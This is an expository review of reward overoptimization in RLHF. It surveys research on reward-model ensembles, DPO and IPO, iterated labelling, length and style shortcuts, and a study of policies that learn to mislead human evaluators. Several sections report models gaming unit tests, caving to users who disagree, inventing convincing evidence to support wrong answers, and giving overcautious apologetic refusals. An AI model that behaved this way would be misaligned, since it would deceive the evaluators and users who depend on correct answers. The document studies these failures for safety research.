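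The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores are pessimistic. The worst-case score uses only the least favourable model, and the uncertainty-weighted score subtracts $w$ times the variance across models. The mean isn't pessimistic, since one model with a very high score can still pull it up.

Suppose three reward models score the poor answer in the three-answer example 0.90, 0.60 and 0.42, and all give the good answer 0.54. The poor answer's mean score is still 0.64, so strong optimization still selects it. Its minimum score is 0.42, so the good answer ranks first if the worst-case score is used instead. But if all three models had scored the poor answer 0.64, the mean and the minimum would both be 0.64 and the variance would be zero, so none of the three formulas can correct an error that all the models share.

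Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained five proxies on identical data, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25 percent of the labels at random. Two labellers with that error rate would agree on 62.5 percent of pairs, near the bottom of the 60 to 75 percent range that the paper gives for agreement between people.

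With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, gold reward did not decline under either pessimistic score, with or without the flipped labels. Both scores raised final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30 percent with exact labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. The mean did about as well with exact labels, but with noisy labels it led to a decline. Developers using the pessimistic scores could therefore sample more answers and get a higher gold reward from the same comparisons.

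The decline was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Pessimistic scores alone only reduced it, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. That weight was a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it caused no noticeable loss of performance. The ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy, so they provided a benefit that larger reward models alone didn't.

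Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

Running five reward models at every step of training takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one reward model three output layers, which share almost all of the network. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against it reached gold rewards similar to those from three complete reward models. That makes ensembles practical for much larger reward models. The similar results may also mean that the complete models were not very different, in which case the members of each ensemble would have made many of the same errors.

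Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, built ensembles from reward models trained in successive rounds of labelling, so the members had seen different data. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the members' scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone, and neither was averaging their weights into a single network. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both worked much better.

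The most recent comparison uses larger policies and examines particular kinds of misbehaviour. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a KL penalty and an averaged ensemble with their own method. They first train a policy, the "hacker", to find answers that a frozen reward model overrates, while training a classifier, the "auditor", to recognize such answers from the reward model's internal activations. When they then train the real policy, they multiply each reward by a power of the auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

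| | Before RL | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Averaged ensemble | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when the user disagrees with a correct answer (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| Games visible unit tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 40.6 | 18.4 |
| Passes held-out tests at first attempt (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 38.4 |

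As before, the KL penalty acted much like early stopping, removing part of the misbehaviour and part of the benefit. The ensemble reduced misbehaviour a little more, but the policy still gamed the unit tests ten times as often as it had before training. Beigi and colleagues argue that disagreement between reward models is a poor signal for such exploits, because models trained on the same data share its biases.

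There are reasons to be cautious about the auditor's advantage. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves, and they averaged the ensemble's scores, which was the weakest option in Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels. They also checked the auditor's examples of good answers against ground truth for each task, which gave the auditor information that the preference labels lacked. This checking may be worth the effort, but it means part of the improvement came from better supervision.

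### Training on the comparisons directly

Developers might hope to avoid the whole problem by not having a separate reward model to exploit. DPO works by turning the solution from the three-answer example around. The best policy there was the starting policy with each share multiplied by $\exp(\text{proxy}/\lambda)$. Taking logarithms shows that any policy $\pi$ is the best policy for some reward, namely

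$$r(a) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \text{constant}$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant, so the predicted choices depend only on the policy. Developers can then fit the policy to the recorded choices as they would fit a reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the rise and fall they found in such methods to how much the comparisons leave undetermined. The loss depends on how the policy treats the compared answers relative to one another, but it does not fix how much probability the policy gives to all other answers.

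They illustrate this with three answers and two labels. One person prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has compared the third with either. These labels can't distinguish a policy that splits its probability equally between the first two answers from one that always gives the third. Both policies fit the labels as well as possible because both treat the first two answers alike.

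Conflicting labels aren't the only cause. Rafailov and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences of actions. The probability of both compared sequences fell, while the probability of sequences outside the comparison rose to a substantial level. Training language models also often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. Quality can still improve at first despite this fall, but some of the lost probability moves to answers that no label covers.

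The form of the loss makes some difference. With DPO, the loss on a pair keeps decreasing as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. IPO, a variant, penalizes gaps that are larger or smaller than a fixed target. It overoptimized less than the other methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This is the most encouraging result in the study, though it rests on one family of models, with GPT-4 as the judge.

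Methods like DPO tend to produce longer and longer answers, which could explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length to the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. The policy must therefore have shortcuts other than length.

### New labels for a changed policy

Fresh labels cover the answers that the policy has come to favour. Ibarz and colleagues' agents exploited loopholes in a frozen reward model, and fresh labels closed them. Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate how much such labels could help with language models.

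Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each. Each round covers $d/k$ and yields the gain for a distance of that length, so the total is

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac dk\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta\, d\ln k$$

The extra rounds add the last term, $\beta d \ln k$, because each new reward model returns the policy to the early part of the curve, where it is steepest. With the made-up values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ from the previous section, one round reaches its peak of 1.79 at 20 nats, and four rounds covering the same distance would reach 4.28. The extra rounds don't change the losses that $\alpha$ captures, such as those from noise in the scores.

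The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances $d$ add up. Those assumptions can't hold for long, because if each round ran to its own peak, ten rounds would improve the average answer by about 18 standard deviations, and further rounds would keep improving it without limit. Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, which they left for others to find.

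Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and used PPO to train a policy with 410 million parameters. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended below its starting value. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point. But most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed a little overoptimization.

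Part of the benefit came from having more labels, because the best method pooled the comparisons from all the rounds. Training each reward model only on the newest 1,000 instructions did somewhat worse than pooling, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but still much better than the first round. So even with the same number of labels, it evidently matters which answers they cover. Collecting labels in rounds can therefore avoid the slow growth in Aouad and colleagues' formula, which assumes that a developer chooses all the pairs before learning anything about the rewards.

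The starting policy for each round also mattered, because correcting the reward model doesn't automatically correct a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Going back to the original policy every time and training it against the improved reward model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth, partly because long training had left its answers with little variety. Starting from a blend of earlier policies brought steady improvement on average but couldn't rescue the runs that had overoptimized most severely.

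These models are tiny, and the number of useful rounds may well depend on model size. The labels are also ideal, because the gold model would score an answer the same way in the fourth round as in the first, however strange the answers have become. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic about evaluators who change along with the policy, and propose that the two often end up with the same blind spots. This is a hypothesis rather than an experimental result, but Wolf and colleagues' design could not have revealed such an effect.

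New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers have tried to keep the reward model up to date without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and updates a small part of that model at every training step. Each update treats the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for a prompt as the preferred and rejected answers. Adding the method to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for chatbots, and by 6.3 percent on Reddit summaries.

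The method updates the reward model as the policy changes, but it has no outside source of correction. In the three-answer example, the reward model would score the poor answer highest and the middling one lowest, and the update would reinforce that ranking. The gains suggest that such errors were not dominant in those tests. The errors would probably matter more if the policy had already found an answer that the reward model confidently overrated.

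### Errors in the labels themselves

More comparisons and fresh labels both raise the peak quality a policy reaches before it declines, and fresh labels help more per label once the policy has moved far from the original data. Pessimistic ensembles also raise the peak, as long as the reward models' scores for bad answers differ from one another. A KL penalty mostly stops the policy at an earlier point on the same curve of rising and then falling quality. Training without a separate reward model still produces that curve, although IPO flattened it at the largest model size tested.

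Nearly all of this evidence concerns reward-model error. When the researchers added mistakes to the labels, they did so at random or more often for close calls. But the camera angle that made the robot hand's hover look like a grasp misled the evaluator in the same way each time. Five reward models trained on those labels would all have scored a hover as highly as a grasp, and an evaluator giving fresh labels from the same angle would have approved the hover again.

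A KL penalty would have helped a little, because it limits every change to the policy, including changes that exploit the evaluator. But to set the penalty, someone has to know when quality has started to fall. The evaluator's ratings would not have shown this, because they would have kept rising while the hand learned to hover.

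## Answer length and other shortcuts that reward models learn

Much of the error in reward models comes from their reliance on a few recognizable features of an answer, of which researchers have studied length the most. Since comparisons don't record why people preferred an answer, a reward model may reward such a feature instead of quality. A policy can then learn to raise its score by adding the feature, which is usually easier than improving the answer.

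*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart. Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The paper then optimized policies partly for predicted hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2 percent with moderate optimization and 2.8 percent with aggressive optimization. Both policies asked about half as many follow-up questions, and in one conversation the most optimized policy said "bye" in every turn. This is an example of the causal Goodhart effect, because "bye" was correlated with hearts in the data but saying goodbye doesn't make users like a message more.

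### How much of the gain was length

Length works the same way on a larger scale. Longer answers tend to contain more information, and people choose the longer of two answers somewhat more than half the time. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of RLHF's apparent success came from answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions, labelled by people), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (conversations, with better and worse answers that software produced by varying the prompt).

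To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward $\bar r$ in each bucket before and after training:

$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$ and $N$ is the total. If training only made answers longer, more of them would fall into the high-scoring buckets, but the averages within buckets would not change and the non-length gain would be zero. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, of which only 0.02 was non-length gain.

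| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer answer (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before and after training (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |
| Win rate over starting policy, learned reward (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate, length as the only reward (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
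| Win rate, longest of 8 answers (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The 2 percent figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, but the share of the reward gain that length did not explain was still only 15 percent. That share may be higher on Stack because answers there were already close to the length limit, so the model could gain less by writing more.

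Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a crude written reward, $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens (156 for WebGPT). Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. On Reddit summaries, a learned reward had clearly beaten ROUGE, but here reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons had no measurable advantage over counting tokens.

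Language models judged these contests and may themselves favour long answers, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won 56 percent of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers won only 48 percent of the time with an average of 141 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to be more descriptive to write longer answers. Without the penalty, its answers grew to 167 tokens and its win rate fell to 53 percent. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful. The experiment supports the claim that the reward models had learned little besides length more strongly than the claim that RLHF only pads answers.

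These reward models were also weak. The one for WebGPT predicted 61.5 percent of held-out labels correctly, and always choosing the longer answer would have predicted 55.7 percent. On each of the three datasets, that rule achieves between 44 and 50 percent of the reward model's improvement over random guessing.

The labels favored longer answers only slightly, so the correlation of 0.72 between length and reward is still surprising. Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking the reward models' confidence in each comparison during training. Confidence stayed near zero for most comparisons. Where it was high, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and most of the confident mistakes were on comparisons where the shorter answer was preferred. The reward models therefore seem to have learned the easy pattern of favoring length from a small set of comparisons, and little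 from the rest.

### Whether people really prefer it

A reward model that scores long answers highly is right to do so if people want the detail. If length merely impresses people, the labels are wrong and the reward model has learned the mistake. If people don't care about length once the content is the same, the reward model has overgeneralized. Ordinary comparisons aren't enough to tell these cases apart, because long answers also differ from short ones in other ways.

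In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For jargon, a language model rewrote an answer to add technical terms while keeping the length roughly equal, then rewrote the result to remove them, so that both versions had been through the same kind of rewriting. The researchers made 100 such pairs for each of five features. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models then scored it. All four models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 77,000 comparisons.

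People and reward models largely agreed about lists. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of the pairs. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5 percent of the time. The preference for lists is therefore a real human preference, though not necessarily a good one.

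For jargon and for vague answers, the reward models disagreed with the majority of judges on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. In the training sample, when only one answer had jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time. They liked jargon much less when the answers differed in little else. The reward models had apparently learned to reward jargon because it appeared alongside other things that made those answers good. Across all five features, the average correlation with the feature was −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models'. With 100 pairs per feature and three judges per pair, the individual figures are rough, but the gap for jargon and vagueness is too large to be noise.

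This test can show that a reward model departs from people's preferences, but not whether those preferences are sound. Judging that requires a standard other than preference, such as correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

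None of the five reward models passed. An older one did no better than chance on the ordinary answers but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite fault, scoring the wrong answer higher more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected. A reader may well dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem but would still prefer it to a wrong one.

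In Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, reward still had a correlation of 0.27 with length on a broad set of answers. A single figure for length bias can therefore hide errors in both directions.

### Confident tone, formatting and familiar style

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a reward model should score a correct answer highest when it is direct, but a wrong answer higher when it is hedged. All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6 percent. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

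Other shortcuts are purely visual. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", and Huang and colleagues add emojis. Under heavier optimization, these surface features can displace the content. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a policy that gave a nearly meaningless answer made of aerospace terms. When a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a Las Vegas trip, the policy wrote at length about the Caribbean and gave no comparison.

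Some reward models' scores depend partly on which language model an answer sounds like. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, equivalent to 4 to 16 percent of the variation in reward rankings. The reward models may have learned this pattern because many public comparisons contain text from these same model families.

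### Preferences that no labeller supplied

The shortcuts above come from patterns in the comparisons. A reward model can also have preferences from before it was trained on any comparisons, because developers usually build it from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked each model "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and 53 variations, including ones about the worst thing ever, and recorded its score for every word in the vocabulary as an answer. They then used psychologists' lists of words about individual achievement ("agency") and relationships ("communion") to compare the models. As answers to the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher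 than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. One developer had built a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma version to variations of "Love".

The difference was already present in the language models. As in DPO, the log-ratio of two policies' probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, here the one that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare words make the raw ratio erratic, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the word's average probability under the two models:

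$$\text{score} = \tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

They then trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. On the Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed for the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference. In a further test with Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, even 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap to the other two. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

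Nobody can say whether "Love" or "Freedom" is the right answer, so preferring one isn't an error in the way that rewarding jargon is. It does show that the labels left the preference undetermined and that it came from the base model. One-word answers are also far from normal use, and the experiments did not train a policy to test whether the preference carries over. If it does, an ensemble built entirely on one base model would probably share it.

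### Why a high benchmark score isn't enough

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answers with known rankings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy, for a reward model $r$, a true reward $r_G$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of answer pairs, as

$$\text{acc}_{\mathcal D}(r) = \mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\mathcal D}\,\mathbb 1\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y)-r(y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(y)-r_G(y'))\big]$$

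This is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and it depends on $\mathcal D$. The pairs in a benchmark come from a fixed collection of models, while in reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's answers. The three-answer example showed how far accuracy can fall as the policy changes.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and compared reward models' scores on it with results after optimization. It has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25 percent. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Scores correlated strongly with the quality of best-of-n sampling, which suggests that accuracy is informative when the policy doesn't change. They predicted PPO results less reliably. A policy could turn out much worse if its reward model came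 from a different model lineage, even if that reward model had scored well. Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to model style may be part of the reason.

The benchmark also contains shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched it automatically for surface features that predict which answer is labelled correct. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning that the label they predict had 161 times higher odds when such an apology was present. A reward model could do well on many of these questions by responding to the apology alone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows a possible consequence, in which overoptimized policies give overcautious replies that open with "I'm sorry". Length had some predictive value (an odds ratio of 2.0) even in a part of RewardBench 2 with several equally correct answers per question.

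Other comparisons of accuracy with later results are less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It compared how three benchmarks ranked reward models with how policies using those models performed. For PPO, the rank correlations were 0.03 and 0.14 for two existing benchmarks and 0.37 for the paper's own. The values suggest that only six models were ranked, in which case even 0.37 could easily be chance. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, the paper's benchmark scored 0.93, while the other two scored 0.66 and 0.70.

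*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The models' accuracy on labels only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policy. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. A reward model that picks the right answer because it is longer is still scored as correct, but its written reasons may reveal the shortcut. Most reward models output only a number, so they can't be checked this way.

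### Removing a shortcut

Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack, where the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens and judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF policy's answers 57 percent of the time. But on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely above chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Length can still decide the easy cases even when labels are balanced overall. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length after ordinary training on Skywork, although it reports no explicit preference for length in that data. Its method reduced this only to 0.47, the lowest of the methods it compared.

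Penalizing length directly can remove useful content. In *CoLD* (2025), a study of reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution, a length penalty alone shortened solutions but did not improve their accuracy, and sometimes reduced it. The paper suggests that the penalty removed necessary steps along with redundant ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add features such as jargon or vagueness to rejected answers from the training data, then trained their reward models to favor the original preferred answers over these altered ones. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. Before this training, the reward models had chosen lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less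 often, so training against these features moved them further from people's preferences. The average score on the original RewardBench barely changed, so it would not have revealed either the improvements or the new errors.

Fein and colleagues left the training data alone and edited the reward model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ of unit length. They then subtracted from each activation $h$ its component along that direction:

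$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along $p$, so the final layer can no longer reward or penalize it. In the older reward model, this cut the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 answers from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had scored long correct answers too low, it raised the correlation slightly. The same method reduced the penalty on hedging, and average benchmark accuracy never fell by as much as a point.

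A direction may also carry information that the reward model needs. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence when the answer was correct. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between favouring high confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. For flattery, no setting worked. Every setting that reduced agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had some other drawback.

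All of these methods need someone to name the shortcut first, which two recent papers try to avoid. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers and kept those that held up when the answers were altered, leaving six likely exploits. Further training on examples built from such exploits improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights training comparisons by their effect on the reward model. Length was the surface feature most closely related to these weights, but the correlation was only −0.23, so length differences account for about 5 percent of the variation in the weights and most of what the method corrected was something else.

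A repaired reward model may still fail when a policy is optimized against it more strongly. Fein and colleagues tested theirs by using it to pick the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, and average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Picking the best of 64 answers is much weaker optimization than the reinforcement learning that made the Reddit summaries worse.

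## Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Labels can also be wrong, as they were with the robot hand, where a clearer view of the scene was enough to correct them. Long answers and computer programs are harder to label correctly, because an evaluator can miss an error even with all the information needed to find it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training a language model with RLHF makes evaluators miss more of its errors.

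They distinguish three quantities. Correctness is what the developers want. Human approval is whether an evaluator with limited time judges an answer correct. The training reward is the automatic score that stands in for approval during training. Labelling error is a gap between correctness and approval, and reward-model error is a gap between approval and the training reward. If a policy exploits only reward-model error, people can still reject the result, as anyone would have rejected the overoptimized Reddit summaries, but if it exploits labelling error, the evaluators who are supposed to catch the fault approve it.

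### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues measured correctness separately from approval by using tasks with settled answers, drawn from QuALITY and APPS. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Three to five people working without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice. APPS is a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests.

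The researchers trained two reward models for the passages. The task-specific one learned from 8,525 items for which people had judged an answer together with an argument for it. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two language models. Programming had too few human judgments to train on, so the researchers observed evaluators and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They therefore set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. This hand-written reward imitates a hurried evaluator well. Its correlation with evaluators' judgments was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators' judgments and true correctness.

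Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and a tool for running their own tests. The researchers had already dismissed recruits who agreed with everything, cheated or worked carelessly. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. For each task, they judged the policy's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which, and nobody judged the same question twice.

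A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator judges correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so a change in the rate can't come from a different mix of questions.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
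| Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | 42.9, 58.5 | 40.8, 48.2 | 31.3, 45.7 |
| False positive rate, before and after (%) | 41.0, 65.1 | 46.7, 70.2 | 29.6, 47.9 |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose (%) | 71 | 76 | 90 |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the policy was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. On passages, they also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after training.

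### How the answers became more convincing

The starting policy's errors were often easy to spot. Its arguments sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and the evidence it made up could be irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its arguments consistently supported a single option and included more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics. They also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so an evaluator couldn't find the error just by looking up the quotation. Faulty causal reasoning also became harder to spot.

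The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied less on reading the code and more on their own tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but evaluators could easily find its error because the faulty step was in a separate function.

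### Why a perfect reward model would not help

Suppose a share $c$ of a policy's answers is right, and evaluators approve right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. A reward model that predicts approval perfectly then gives an average reward of

$$c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Training can raise the average reward by making more answers right, which gains $t-f$ for each answer corrected, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises $f$. Suppose half the answers are right ($c = 0.5$), evaluators approve 70 percent of right answers ($t = 0.7$, a made-up figure), and they approve 41 percent of wrong ones ($f = 0.41$, the false positive rate before training with the task-specific reward). Raising $f$ to 0.65, as in the experiment, adds 0.12 to the average reward. To gain as much by correcting answers, the policy would have to raise its share of right answers from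 50 to 91 percent. Making wrong answers more convincing also weakens the incentive to be right, because if $t$ stays the same, correcting an answer gains only 0.05 instead of 0.29.

The reward model makes no mistakes in this calculation, so the remedies for reward-model error would not help, just as they would not have helped with the robot hand. Optimization would favour whichever wrong answers these evaluators are most likely to approve. Developers who check a few answers themselves may not notice, because they are also human and can make the same mistakes, as Wen and colleagues point out.

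If evaluators approve more wrong answers because of what the reward measures, training on correctness itself should cause a much smaller increase. Wen and colleagues tried this and tested the result on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false positives increased far less than with the original training rewards, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On passages, evaluators often chose "not sure", because this reward did nothing to improve the arguments.

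### What the reward models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that bugs may account for much of this result. They started from the original code, intending to build on the work, and reproduced the basic pattern on QuALITY: training reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. But each of their trained policies chose a single option, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The published starting policy already chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

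This happened because of how the code prepared the models' inputs. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could judge the argument by little except how convincing it sounded. The code also cut the policy's input to a few hundred tokens, so the policy received only the opening of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of raising $c$ in the formula above, so it could raise its reward only by raising $f$.

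They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, which required a newer language model that accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. The policy learned to answer correctly once it was able to, even though its reward still came from a model trained on ordinary human preferences.

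Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in this setting, but one of their own checks goes against that. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the changed prompts must also have made some difference. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had lost their ending and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens. This limit may encourage dense code, which helped mislead the evaluators, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task to find out.

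Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Their first author added that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. This reply has some merit, since a passage of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the evaluators had three minutes. But a person in a hurry can still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward models could not do. The judges in the earlier study also had other aids. And the limits of human evaluators do not justify withholding most of the passage from the policy.

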